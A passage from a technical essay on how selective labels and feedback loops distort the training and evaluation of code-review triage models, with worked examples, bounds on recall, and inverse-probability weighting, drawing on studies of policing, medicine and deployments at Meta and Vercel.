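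*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows how a small difference between neighbourhoods can become fixed in this way, and how a lasting difference can appear where there was none. In its model, one officer covers two neighbourhoods, and an urn holds red balls for one and black balls for the other. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching neighbourhood. If the patrol finds a crime, the officer adds another ball of that colour. The share of red balls is the running estimate of the red neighbourhood's share of crime.

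If the two crime rates are equal, the share of red balls tends to a random value instead of the correct value of one half. The distribution of that random value depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. With one of each, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If the rates differ even slightly, such as 10% and 11%, the share of patrols going to the neighbourhood with the higher rate tends to 100%.

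The urn always gives each neighbourhood some chance of a visit, so the overlap condition holds every day. The estimate is wrong because it counts crimes found without adjusting for the number of patrols. A review team would make the same mistake if it ranked directories by how many defects reviewers had found in them. Ensign and colleagues correct the count by discarding records. If the officer spends 90% of days in one neighbourhood, the correction drops 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in the other. The urn then converges to the true ratio of crime rates.

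Police also hear about crimes from residents, much as engineers hear about defects from incidents. These reports weaken the feedback loop but don't remove it. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, the first neighbourhood has 47.6% of the crime. If reports are accurate and count as much as discoveries, the paper's formula gives it 46.4% of the patrols, close to its share of the crime.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. When it used only the crimes that police discovered, the model eventually sent the whole force to the neighbourhood with the most past incidents, although that neighbourhood had only 56.7% of the crime in the two being compared. Reports probably help code review less than this model assumes, because engineers in the running example trace only one in ten of the defects that reach production, and the share of defects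 that reach production depends on where reviewers were assigned.

The analogy is limited because the paper's goal is to send police to each area in proportion to its crime, whereas a review team might be content to send every reviewer to the riskiest code. But the team's estimate would show almost no defects in other code that may be nearly as bad, and it wouldn't rise if that code later got worse.

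### Learning that reviewed code is safe

Judged by incident labels alone, payments changes look half as risky as the rest, because reviewers have already removed most of their defects. A model retrained on those labels therefore sends the 2,000 available reviews to other code. It can't distinguish between the 8,000 changes in that code, and the table's figures are calculated as if the team picked 2,000 of them at random.

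| Month | Changes that reviewers read | Recorded rate, payments | Recorded rate, everything else | Defects reaching production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 payments changes | 0.10% | 0.20% | 180 |
| 2 | 2,000 other changes | 0.50% | 0.16% | 228 |
| 3 | 2,000 payments changes | 0.10% | 0.20% | 180 |
| 4 | 2,000 other changes | 0.50% | 0.16% | 228 |

In month 2, all 100 payments defects reach production and the recorded rate for payments rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. Reviewers return to payments after the next retraining, the recorded rate falls, and they leave again after the retraining that follows. Every second month, 48 more defects reach production than if the reviewers had stayed with payments. Keeping old records slows the alternation but doesn't end it. If each model trained on all the months so far, reviewers would leave payments in months 2, 6 and 10.

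*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) describes the same difficulty in medicine, where doctors act on a risk score before anyone observes the outcome. In one example, risk assessments in an unvaccinated population lead to widespread flu vaccination. A later assessment finds that flu is rare, which makes vaccination seem no longer necessary. In another example, a score shows that a drug makes emergency hospital admission more likely, so doctors take patients off it. A new score fitted to the patients' original prescriptions and their later outcomes will underestimate the drug's danger.

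Liley and colleagues trace the error to analysts assuming that the old model no longer fits because the world has changed, when the gap between prediction and outcome comes from people acting on the prediction. A payments team could easily make the same mistake if its incident rate fell from 0.5% to 0.1% after reviewers arrived, because the drop would look exactly like an improvement in the code. The mistake could affect Meta's score through its inputs as well as its labels, since its predictors include earlier incidents in a file.

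They also prove that a better method of fitting the model can worsen its performance once interventions are in place. A team might upgrade its model, find that its predictions match outcomes less well, and return to the older version for the wrong reason.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give a general theory of such loops in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In code review, a high risk score usually makes an incident less likely, because it brings in a reviewer who prevents the incident.

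They write D(θ) for the data that result when people act on a model with parameters θ. Retraining picks the parameters that best fit the data produced under the previous model:

θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average loss on D(θ(t))

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model. The theory also covers selective labels if D(θ) describes what the team records. In the running example, the true defect rates stay constant, but the recorded rates depend on which changes the model flags. The model trained on pooled labels is performatively stable from the first month.

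Some feedback loops have no stable model. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts at least one half and 1 if it predicts less. Code review would work this way for a kind of change that always causes an incident unless reviewed, if reviewers never failed and read every change with a predicted risk of at least one half. Retraining then gives the predictions 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which is the simplest form of the alternation in the table.

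Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions. The loss function must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at least as steeply as some constant γ. Its gradient must change smoothly, at a rate of at most β. Finally, the data must respond only weakly to the model, with ε < γ/β, where ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the parameters. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is one half, ten rounds remove more than 99.9% of the original distance.

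According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the three conditions fails. A review threshold may violate the weak-response condition. Valdrighi and colleagues note that thresholds can do this because a tiny change in the parameters may move a large group of cases across them. In the table, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point moves every reviewer.

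*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a recent result that needs no such limit on how the data respond. If a learning method's average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, then choosing at random among all the models it has produced comes closer and closer to stability.

A gradual response to risk scores can also stabilize the loop. Liley and colleagues assume doctors intervene more when the score is higher, so a higher score this year leads to a lower one next year. Only one score then stays the same from year to year. If interventions increase gradually enough with the score, successive scores converge to that value. But if a small rise in one score near that value causes an equal or larger fall in the next, the scores end up alternating between two values.

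Scores for payments changes can either settle or keep alternating. Suppose the chance of review rises in proportion to the previous month's score and reaches 100% at a score of 0.5%. Each new score is then 0.5% minus 0.8 times the last one, and the scores settle at about 0.28%. If review instead becomes certain at a score of a third of a percent, the multiplier is 1.2 and the scores end up alternating between 0.10% and 0.38%.

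The 0.28% that the score settles at is still a poor guide to whether payments changes need review. An unreviewed payments change has a 0.5% chance of causing a traced incident, compared with 0.1% for a reviewed one. The score is an average of these two rates, weighted by how often the score itself sends payments changes to reviewers. Liley and colleagues find that the value that scores converge on does not, in general, minimise harm for a given cost of intervention.

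*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a problem in which retraining converges to the model with the highest loss on the data it produces. By contrast, Perdomo and colleagues show that if the loss also changes at a limited rate as the data vary, every stable model is close to the best one when the data respond weakly to the model. But both results concern only how well a model predicts the labels in the data. The pooled model in the running example does very well by that standard, because it predicts recorded rates of 4.1% and 0.2% and the team then records those rates. The 144 unread defects that never cause a traced incident do not count against it.

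### When the loop does no harm

Retraining on triaged data can be safe, for instance when the model is correctly specified, meaning its mathematical form matches the true relationship between features and defects, and labels are missing at random given those features. Such a model can learn the relationship from reviewed changes and apply it elsewhere. If the chance of a defect depended only on a change's size, in the same way throughout the codebase, payments changes of many sizes would provide enough information to score other code. However, the reviewed changes must vary enough to determine every parameter, and in the running example they don't, because the only feature has the same value in all of them. Reviews of payments changes also can't confirm that the relationship holds outside payments.

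The team can rely less on the model's form if labels are missing at random and every kind of change has some chance of review. If reviewers read a random 5% of the other 8,000 changes, they would read 400 and find about six of the eight defects in them. The estimated defect rate would be 1.6%, against 4.0% for payments. Both figures are a fifth too low because reviewers miss one defect in five, but their ratio is right. The 1.6% estimate would also rise if the code got worse. As the urn shows, the team would have to calculate defect rates among reviewed changes rather than count defects.

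Incidents can correct the score if they are frequent enough. Suppose other code became twice as risky as payments code, with a true defect rate of 10%. Under pooled labels, its recorded rate would overtake that of payments code only if more than 44% of the defects reaching production caused traced incidents. In the running example, only 10% do. This loop poses little risk to a team whose defects nearly always cause prompt, traceable failures, but much more to a team worried about slow data corruption or security holes.

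For the loop to occur, someone must also act on the score. Liley and colleagues consider ordinary retraining appropriate for scores used only for information, such as a heart-surgery score when it gives patients a prognosis but does not guide the decision to operate. Similarly, a triage model does not affect its own training data if it only logs its scores and the team reviews changes as before.

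### Loops through track records, prompts and test sets

A triage system can have a feedback loop even if nobody retrains its model. Meta's coding agent works from pre-written instructions called runbooks, and Adams and colleagues describe how a runbook qualifies to have its changes merged without human review. Over the previous 60 days, it must have caused no production incidents, had few reverts and few rejections by human reviewers, and merged enough changes for these figures to be meaningful. Approved runbooks with strong safety records get a risk threshold of P50 instead of P20, and some can merge up to 2,000 changes a day. Meta also adjusts thresholds based on what it learns from monitoring the system, and relaxed one from P25 to P50.

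These rules respond to visible failures, and Meta can permanently block a runbook that causes an incident. But a low rejection rate is weaker evidence once humans read fewer of the runbook's changes. A runbook with a good record gets less human review, and that alone can improve part of its record. Adams and colleagues reported no loss of safety after the threshold change, but they acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random, and they leave the rate of escaped defects for future work.

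A similar loop could develop if a language model triages changes using a written prompt that describes which ones are safe. Suppose that when someone complains about a decision, an engineer edits the prompt and adds the case to a test set that every later version must pass. The model's weights stay fixed, but the complaints shape its decisions as training labels would, and they are just as selective. An author whose sound change waits two days for a reviewer notices the delay and can complain, but nobody complains about a defect that merged unread and has not yet caused a visible failure.

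In the running example, reviewers find nothing in 1,920 payments changes a month. If the author complains in one in ten of these cases, the test set gains 192 changes that the prompt should have passed. Incidents traced to unread changes add 16 that it should have flagged, and the other 144 defects in unread changes add none. Anyone revising the prompt to fit these cases has 12 times as many reasons to loosen it as to tighten it.

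The test set can also reward a prompt for repeating old mistakes. If the team adds ordinary unread changes without traced incidents and marks them as correctly passed, about 1.8% of them will be defective, and a better prompt that flagged those would lose marks. Unlike a model trained only on the team's records, a language model has learned about code from many other sources and may recognise defects that the team has never recorded. Whether it still does so after a revision depends on whether the test set rewards it.

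### How much of this comes from code review

Researchers have measured parts of the feedback loop on code, though mostly by replaying the histories of open-source projects. The evidence for what happens over many rounds of retraining comes from other fields.

| Link in the loop | Evidence from code | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scores decide which changes a human reads | Adams and colleagues document it in use at Meta | Not needed |
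| Inspecting flagged changes alters the labels, and the labels alter the next model | Song and colleagues replayed 14 projects with simulated inspectors | Simulated lending, in Valdrighi and colleagues |
| Repeated rounds fix attention on one area | Inferred | Mathematical model and simulated policing, in Ensign and colleagues |
| Review lowers the incident rate, which lowers the next score | Inferred | Mathematical analysis of medical scores, in Liley and colleagues |
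| Complaints loosen a prompt and its test set | Inferred | None in these studies |

The evidence from other fields is mostly mathematics and simulation. Ensign and colleagues used real incident records from Oakland, but the crime rates were estimates and no police force followed the simulated patrols. Valdrighi and colleagues used real credit-score data for their applicants but invented how the scores responded to lending decisions. These studies show that the mechanisms follow from their assumptions, but they can't establish how large the effects are in a working software team. Measuring the effects directly would require defect rates for unread changes over several rounds of retraining.

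## What accuracy figures and revert rates can show

Teams that use triage usually judge it by an accuracy score calculated from known defects and by how often engineers revert changes that merged without human review. Both figures are easy to collect, but they reflect only the problems that somebody noticed.

### Apparent and true recall

The team in the running example might first measure its model's recall, which is the share of defective changes that the model flags. The team's records for the month show 98 defects, 82 of them in flagged changes, so recall appears to be 84%. But 260 changes were actually defective, and the model flagged 100 of them, so its true recall is 38%.

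The gap arises because a defect has an 82% chance of entering the records if the model flagged the change and a 10% chance if it didn't. The effect is easiest to calculate in odds, here the number of defects in flagged changes divided by the number in unflagged ones:

apparent odds = true odds × (0.82 / 0.10)

The true odds are 100/160, or 0.625. Multiplying by 8.2 gives 5.125, which corresponds to a recall of 84%.

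The same factor inflates apparent recall even for a model with no skill. If the team sent 2,000 changes a month to reviewers at random, true recall would be 20% and apparent recall 67%. Poor record-keeping also raises apparent recall. If engineers traced one in twenty of the defects that reach production, instead of one in ten, apparent recall would rise to 91%. If they traced one in five, it would fall to 72%, though the model would be no worse.

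Testing on old records also biases comparisons towards the current model and against any replacement. Suppose a new model flagged 2,000 changes outside payments that contained 140 of the 160 defects there. Its true recall would be 54%, but its recall measured on the month's records would be at most 16%, because the team knows of only 16 defects in that code. Measured precision is much closer to the truth for the current model, because reviewers read every change it flags. The records show defects in 4.1% of those changes, and the true figure is 5%.

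Verification bias inflates sensitivity in medical studies in the same way. But missing labels can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) simulated a model with a true sensitivity of 75%. Its estimated sensitivity was 63% when the labels came mainly from borderline cases and 85% when they came mainly from clear-cut ones.

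They also simulated the use of models that warn doctors when a laboratory test has a predictable result. If doctors cancel those tests, the remaining ones are the hardest to predict, and a standard measure of the models' accuracy comes out up to 20% too low. A hospital might then withdraw a tool that works. Cancelling predictable tests removes labels from results confidently predicted to be normal or abnormal, whereas review triage removes labels only from changes that look safe. The defects that triage misses are in those changes, so they go uncounted and recall looks too high.

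Incomplete incident records can make a model's recall look higher than it is, even before a team acts on its risk scores. Kurup and colleagues report that one of their models caught 78.8% of the 149 changes labeled risky in the Prime Video data, and that 92.6% of the changes it flagged had that label. These figures imply that it flagged about 127 of the 2,980 changes, including about nine labeled non-risky. If incident reports had caught only half of the faulty changes, another 149 of those labeled non-risky would be faulty. The model could have flagged at most about nine of these, so its recall would be at most 42%.

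### Meta's RADAR

Once a system is in use, companies tend to watch what happens after changes merge. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes a team at Anthropic that tries to minimize human review time without increasing reverts or incidents. Automated approval is spreading. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, now lets an AI reviewer approve its maintainers' changes through an open-source system based on RADAR.

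Incident counts can be too imprecise for this purpose. If the team in the running example stopped reviewing payments changes, 260 defects a month would reach production instead of 180, but traced incidents would rise only from 18 to 26. When incidents average 18 a month, the counts for two months differ by eight or more about one time in five by chance alone.

Meta has published the largest set of results. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the incident rate of other changes at Meta. These differences are too large, across too many changes, to plausibly be due to chance, but selection can explain much of them.

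RADAR picks changes that are unlikely to cause trouble. Its language model can accept a change only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and it places every edit in a safe category, such as formatting, documentation or the removal of dead code. The risk score also separates riskier changes from safer ones. In the example from the first section, flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% contain the remaining 40%, so flagged changes would cause incidents at 13.5 times the rate of unflagged ones even if every change got the same review.

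Meta (2025) gives other evidence that the score finds changes with few incidents. The company reports that during a partner event in 2024 it merged more than 10,000 changes that a code freeze would once have blocked, with minimal effect on production. But a team deciding whether to drop review needs to compare low-risk changes with and without human review, and RADAR's headline ratios compare low-risk changes with all other changes.

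The ratios' denominator also includes more than 200,000 changes that RADAR reviewed but did not merge, so the ratios don't describe only changes that merged unread. RADAR also lets some changes by human authors merge on condition that a colleague reviews them afterwards, and waives that review only if they meet stricter criteria. These deferred reviews could show how many defects RADAR passes, at least in the changes they cover, but the paper's safety measures are reverts and incidents.

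The paper's most direct evidence about the value of review is in a footnote. Domain experts examined every incident by hand and, although the wording is awkward, seem to have judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This deserves some weight because it addresses what would have happened with a reviewer. But the experts judged in hindsight and considered only defects that led to incidents, and reviewers might be good at catching other kinds.

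Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are imperfect, since engineers may fix a fault without declaring an incident, revert a change as a precaution, or blame the wrong change when several merge close together. The mix of changes RADAR handled also shifted as Meta extended the system, which complicates comparisons over time.

This last problem affects the paper's evidence on loosening the risk threshold. Meta moved the threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile, so that the safest half of changes could qualify instead of the safest quarter. Adams and colleagues conclude that this raised the share of changes RADAR approved without making production less safe. They give the approval rate after the move, 60.31%, but not the rate before it. The safety figures are the one third and one fiftieth cited earlier, calculated over all of the roughly 535,000 changes, and the paper reports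 no statistical test of the move's effect.

A cumulative figure would hide a fair amount of deterioration. If a quarter of the changes came after the threshold was loosened and their incident rate doubled, the overall rate would rise by only 25%. The changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles matter most, since the safest quarter already qualified. These newly eligible changes could have three times the incident rate of the safest quarter, while the average for the safest half would be only twice that of the safest quarter. Meta may well have been right to loosen the threshold, but these figures aren't enough to confirm it.

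A runbook's low human rejection rate is weaker evidence once reviewers see fewer of its changes, a problem Adams and colleagues do not discuss. If reviewers would reject 10% of a runbook's changes, they would almost certainly reject at least one of 100 changes, but if they read only five, they would reject none 59% of the time. Meta requires a minimum number of merged changes, but this doesn't guarantee a minimum number of human reviews. The changes that humans still read may also be the ones RADAR refused to merge, which could make the rejection rate too high.

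*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of review at Meta. The trial took 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5% and randomly assigned about half to an extra reviewer, with a warning if the code's author tried to merge without that reviewer's approval. Code authors abandoned 13% more changes in this group, and 9.56% more of the final versions scored below the high-risk threshold. Because assignment was random, these differences can be attributed to the new process. But the outcomes were activity and risk scores, and the researchers acknowledge that a lower score is a model's output, not an observed reduction in incidents. The trial also included only the changes that Meta was least likely to let through unread.

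### Vercel's experiment

Vercel, a web-hosting company, has published a comparison of low-risk changes merged with and without human review. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes a codebase that receives more than 400 changes a week. Every change used to need a human's approval. Now a language model labels each one as high or low risk. High-risk changes, such as those to authentication or payments, still need a reviewer. Low-risk changes can merge without one, though anyone can ask for a review.

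When Vercel first introduced the system, the labels had no effect, and the team spent about three weeks refining the prompt. Engineers then saw the labels and could dispute them before they took effect. After that, 671 low-risk changes skipped review, and engineers reverted none of them. Another 513 low-risk changes were reviewed anyway, and engineers reverted two (0.39%). Phamous and colleagues conclude that skipping review made no measurable difference.

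With no reverts in 671 changes, a standard 95% confidence interval puts the underlying revert rate below 0.6%. That is under the 1% limit Vercel had set and well under the 1.7% rate for all changes before the experiment. Some of the drop from 1.7% must come from selection, because the earlier figure included high-risk changes.

However, the experiment's comparison of reviewed and unreviewed changes rests on two reverts. If skipping review had no effect on the revert rate, both would fall in the reviewed group 19% of the time. If skipping review doubled the rate, that would still happen about 8% of the time, too often to rule out a doubling by the usual 5% standard. With a fourfold increase, the chance would be 2.6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 0.39%, Vercel would need about 6,000 changes in each group. At 400 changes a week, that would take 30 weeks, even if every change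 to the codebase were included. A doubling alone would not have stopped the experiment, since Vercel had decided to end it only if reverts or production rollbacks exceeded three times their earlier rates or if engineers turned against it.

Vercel did not randomly choose which low-risk changes got a reviewer. If authors asked for help with changes that worried them, the reviewed group was already riskier, and skipping review would look safer than it is. Some teams apparently kept reviewing out of habit or to share knowledge, which might not bias the result much. The counts don't show how many reviews happened for each reason.

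A revert also requires someone to notice a problem. In the running example, 671 unread changes would contain about 13 defects, of which one in ten would cause a traced incident. The team would have a 26% chance of seeing no incidents. At Vercel, reviewers requested revisions to 0.9% of low-risk changes, while engineers reverted 0.2%. Reviewers may therefore notice problems that would not later lead to a revert, although not all of their requests would have concerned defects.

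The case for both companies depends partly on how good human review was before. At Vercel, reviewers had approved more than half of all changes without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. If they were barely reading the changes, the company lost little by letting some changes skip human review. The quick approvals are better evidence of careless reading than the missing comments, because careful reviewers would also leave most changes without a comment. Those in the running example find four in five defects but have nothing to report on 96% of the payments changes they read.

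Triage may also improve the reviews that remain. After Vercel's change, the average reviewer's load fell from 13 changes a week to just over five. Large high-risk changes waited 9 hours for their first review instead of 24.7, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other things may have changed, but a less crowded queue is a plausible cause.

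Comparing triage with careful review of every change would therefore be unfair, because few teams now have enough reviewer time for that. If the team in the running example had to read all 10,000 changes and its reviewers had to hurry, they would need to find at least 31% of defects to match the 80 they find by reading payments changes carefully. Some groups at Meta have thousands of changes awaiting review, so Meta could reasonably doubt that its reviewers would find more defects by reading everything. Triage can be the best use of limited reviewer time and still let through many defects that nobody counts.

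### Worst-case bounds

A team that doesn't want to guess at its missing labels can instead work out every value of recall that its records allow. Let F be the number of defective changes that the model flagged and U the number that it did not. Then

recall = F / (F + U)

Suppose for now that the 82 known payments defects are all there are, so F = 82. The team has traced 16 incidents to unread changes, so U is at least 16. The records don't rule out a defect in every one of the 8,000 unread changes, so U could be as high as 8,000. Recall is therefore between 82/8,082 (about 1%) and 82/98 (about 84%). The apparent recall of 84% is correct only if every unread change without a traced incident has no defect.

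More months of the same records would not narrow the range, because the uncertainty comes from labels that the team never collects. An ordinary confidence interval leaves out this uncertainty and reflects only the limited number of labels in the records. Allowing for reviewers' mistakes widens the range slightly. If F could be 100, the upper bound would rise to 86%.

Narrowing the range requires an assumption. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, studied a more extreme version of the problem early in the pandemic, when Illinois, New York and Italy had tested less than 2% of their populations. Without any assumption about untested people, the infection rate could have been almost anything. But tests went mainly to people with symptoms or known contacts, so it was reasonable to assume that untested people were no more likely to have been infected than tested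 ones. This assumption, which they called testing monotonicity, and an allowance for false negatives put the infection rate in Italy between 0.3% and 51% on 6 April 2020. Even that wide range implied that at most 8.6% of infected people had died, compared with 12.5% of confirmed cases.

The review team could similarly assume that unread changes are no more likely to be defective than payments changes. At the recorded payments rate of 4.1%, the 8,000 unread changes would contain at most 328 defects. The lower bound on recall then rises to 82/410, or 20%.

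The bound is 20% because the model flags 20% of changes. If flagged and unflagged changes were equally likely to be defective, the model would catch 20% of defects. Assuming that flagged changes are at least as risky as unflagged ones amounts to assuming that the model is no worse than random selection. For the same reason, the bound still holds if reviewers make mistakes, provided the assumption is about true defect rates, not recorded ones.

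Whether a team should accept the assumption depends on how much it trusts the ranking it is testing. Manski and Molinari had independent grounds for theirs, since doctors knew that symptoms were a sign of infection. A blind spot is a case in which the ranking is wrong. If AI agents raised the defect rate outside payments to 8%, as in an earlier example, 640 changes there would be defective and true recall would be 14%, below the minimum implied by the assumption.

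*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* describes an approach between assuming nothing and assuming that the ranking is right. The analyst assumes a limit on how far outcome rates can differ between observed and unobserved cases with the same features, calculates the resulting bounds on recall or another measure, and repeats the calculation with different limits. In data on personal loans from an Australian bank, ignoring unobserved confounding made a credit score look more accurate for people with higher incomes. The paper reports how strong the confounding would have to be for that difference to disappear, which it calls the breakdown level.

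Their method requires some overlap, which strict triage removes, but the idea of a breakdown level is still useful. Suppose the review team wants to claim that its model catches at least half of all defects. With F = 82, the claim holds only if the unread changes contain at most 82 defects, a rate of about 1.0%. The team may not know the rate, but it can ask whether its engineers believe that 99 in 100 unread changes are sound. In the example, only 98 in 100 are sound, so the claim is false.

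### Rare, severe losses

Recall counts every missed defect equally, and averages can hide a small number of very bad predictions. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) derives worst-case bounds for the largest errors, measured by conditional value-at-risk. At the 95% level, this is the average loss among the worst 5% of cases.

Loss here means how wrong a prediction was. With squared error, a model that gives a change a 1% chance of being defective has a loss of 0.0001 if the change is sound and 0.98 if it is defective. Defective changes that the model considered safe therefore have some of the largest losses, and triage leaves most of them unlabeled. Loss does not reflect how much damage a defect does, so to study severe harm, a team would have to predict severe defects rather than all defects.

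In one of the paper's examples, no amount of data from the same process could show which of two models is better. Only a quarter of cases have labels, and half of those labels are positive. One model always predicts 0 and the other always predicts 1, so each is wrong on half of the labelled cases. If all the hidden labels are 0, the average loss among the worst half of all cases is 0.25 for the first model and 1 for the second. If the hidden labels are all 1, these figures are reversed.

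Mansouri narrows the possibilities by limiting how far the odds of a positive outcome can differ between hidden and observed cases with the same features. The limit is a ratio, Γ. At Γ = 1 the odds are equal, and at Γ = 2 the hidden odds can be anywhere from half to twice the observed odds. The paper then gives the exact range of tail losses that the data and the limit allow. The analyst has to choose Γ from outside knowledge, and a value that looks modest can be badly wrong. In the first section's variation on the running example, where uneasy programmers asked for reviews, the odds of a defect were 19 times as high among reviewed changes as among unread ones, so a range calculated with Γ = 3 would not contain the true value.

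The paper separates this kind of uncertainty from ordinary sampling error. In simulations with Γ = 2, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 cases reduced the average width of the reported range from 0.614 to 0.147. Uncertainty about hidden labels accounted for 0.095 of the 0.147, and more data of the same kind could not reduce it.

Missing outcomes can also change which model looks best. Mansouri compared three models on data from LendingClub, an online lender. Among accepted loans, the model that gave extra weight to defaults had the smallest tail loss. When the estimates covered all applicants, with Γ = 1, it had the largest. Those estimates rely on extrapolation, because LendingClub had lent to none of the 180,903 applicants, out of 390,644, with credit scores below 660. Estimating outcomes for code that reviewers never read requires the same kind of extrapolation.

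Mansouri's test on loans with known repayment outcomes is more reassuring. Mansouri hid just over half of the outcomes in a way consistent with Γ = 3. With the limit correctly set at Γ = 3 and a 95% tail, the method ranked 37 of 60 pairs of models, all correctly, and left 23 undecided. With the limit set at Γ = 1, it ranked all 120 pairs across two tail levels but got 16 wrong.

The bounds can also show which missing labels would be most useful. Mansouri's rule favours cases whose outcome is uncertain and would greatly change the tail loss, relative to the effort of finding it out. In the loan test, revealing about 16% of the hidden labels in this order removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty for a fixed model and loss cutoff, compared with 16% for labels picked at random. The rule differs from the common practice of checking the cases a model is least sure about. A prediction of 50% has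 the same squared error whichever way the case turns out, so its label does little to settle how bad the worst errors are. A review team may learn more by checking a change that the model confidently predicts is safe, if there is real doubt about that kind of code.

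## Estimating how another triage policy would have performed

The bounds on recall are wide because nobody reads the unflagged changes. If the team reads even a few of them, picked at random with a known probability, it can replace the bounds with an estimate. It can also estimate how triage policies it has never used would have performed. Researchers call this counterfactual evaluation, or off-policy evaluation.

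Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) ask in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* how the advertising system on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, would have performed if a different model had been running when the company collected its data. Old data are sometimes enough to answer such a question directly. An engineer can test a new image classifier on old images, because the correct label for an image doesn't depend on which classifier was in use. A triage team can also run a new model on last month's changes and see which ones it would have flagged. But the team has no review findings for the changes that nobody read, so it has to use the findings from the changes that were read to estimate what reviewers would have found in the rest.

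### Weighting the reviewed changes

In the running example, suppose the team still sends all 2,000 payments changes to reviewers, and a computer now gives each of the other 8,000 changes a 5% chance of review. The routing probability e(X) is then 1 for payments changes and 0.05 for the rest. About one in 20 of the other changes gets a reviewer, so each one that does can stand for 20. The inverse-probability estimator therefore counts it 20 times:

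estimated number of defects = sum over all changes of R × Y / e(X)

Unread changes add nothing to the sum because R is 0 for them, so the team doesn't need their labels.

To see why the estimate is right on average, consider one change with features x. It contributes Y/e(x) if somebody reviews it and 0 if nobody does. When labels are missing at random, the chance of review is e(x) whether or not the change is defective, so the expected contribution is

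e(x) × P(Y = 1 | X = x) / e(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x)

The routing probability cancels, which leaves the true defect rate. This works only if the team divides by the probability it actually used and that probability, e(x), is above zero, since otherwise the division is undefined. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) relies on the same two assumptions, missing at random and overlap, to get exact answers instead of bounds. Analysts usually have to argue that labels are missing at random, but a computer's random draw guarantees it, because the draw can't depend on whether a change is defective.

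To evaluate another policy, the team counts only the changes that the policy would have flagged. Let π(X) be 1 for those changes and 0 for the rest. Then

defects the policy would have caught = sum over all changes of π(X) × R × Y / e(X)

A team can use one log to evaluate any number of policies, including ones devised after it collected the data. The usual alternative is an A/B test, which runs each policy live on its own share of cases and so needs more data for every policy added. In *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) describe a Microsoft service built on logged probabilities. The error of its estimates grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies, and they cite a calculation that the data for 21 A/B tests would be enough to evaluate a billion policies.

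### One month of random reviews

At 5%, reviewers read about 400 of the 8,000 changes outside payments. Those 400 contain about eight defects, and reviewers would typically find six or seven of them. If they find six, the estimate is 6 × 20 = 120 defects. They would have found 128 if they had read all 8,000 changes.

The estimate is close, but it depends on only six findings. If the count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events, the 95% interval for the expected number of findings is 2.2 to 13.1. Multiplying by 20 gives an interval of roughly 44 to 261.

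Reviewers also found 80 defects in payments changes, so the estimated total is 200, and the triage model's estimated recall is 80/200, or 40%. The true recall is 38%. The interval for recall, 23% to 65%, is wide but still informative. Before the random reviews, the team would have estimated recall at 84% from its records, with worst-case bounds of 1% and 84%.

The team can also test the replacement model from the previous section more fairly. That model flagged 2,000 changes containing 140 of the 160 defects outside payments. If five of the six defects found in the random reviews are in changes it would have flagged, the team would estimate that reviewers would catch 100 defects a month under the new model (the true number is 112), compared with 80 under the current one. The interval for the new model's estimate is 32 to 233, so one month of random reviews isn't enough to tell which model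 is better. A year of random reviews would produce about 77 findings and narrow the interval to between roughly a fifth below the estimate and a quarter above it, provided the code and the reviewers stayed much the same.

All these figures count only findable defects, the ones that reviewers would notice if they read the change. When a reviewer misses a defect, it is logged as Y = 0, and weighting can't recover it. If reviewers find a share d of defects, the expected contribution of a change is d × P(Y = 1 | X = x). A team that knew d was 0.8 could divide 120 by 0.8 to get 150 (the true number is 160), but few teams know how much their reviewers miss. Reviewers might also read the randomly selected changes less carefully because they know the model rated them safe, which would lower d for the changes the team wants to learn about.

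Counting the defects that reviewers would find is often the right way to compare triage policies, since sending a change to a reviewer prevents nothing if the reviewer would miss the defect. But this count is a poor guide to whether unread code is safe, because a defect that reviewers would miss may still cause an incident.

### Small probabilities and steadier estimates

Very small routing probabilities make the estimate erratic. If p is the rate of findable defects and e is the chance of review, each change contributes a variance of p/e − p². At the example's rate of 1.6%, lowering the chance of review from 5% to 0.1% raises this variance 50-fold, from 0.32 to 16. With a 0.1% chance, reviewers would read about eight of the 8,000 changes each month. They would find no defects in 88% of months, making the estimate 0, and in the other months it would be at least 1,000. The long-run average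 would be the correct 128, but no single month's estimate would be useful.

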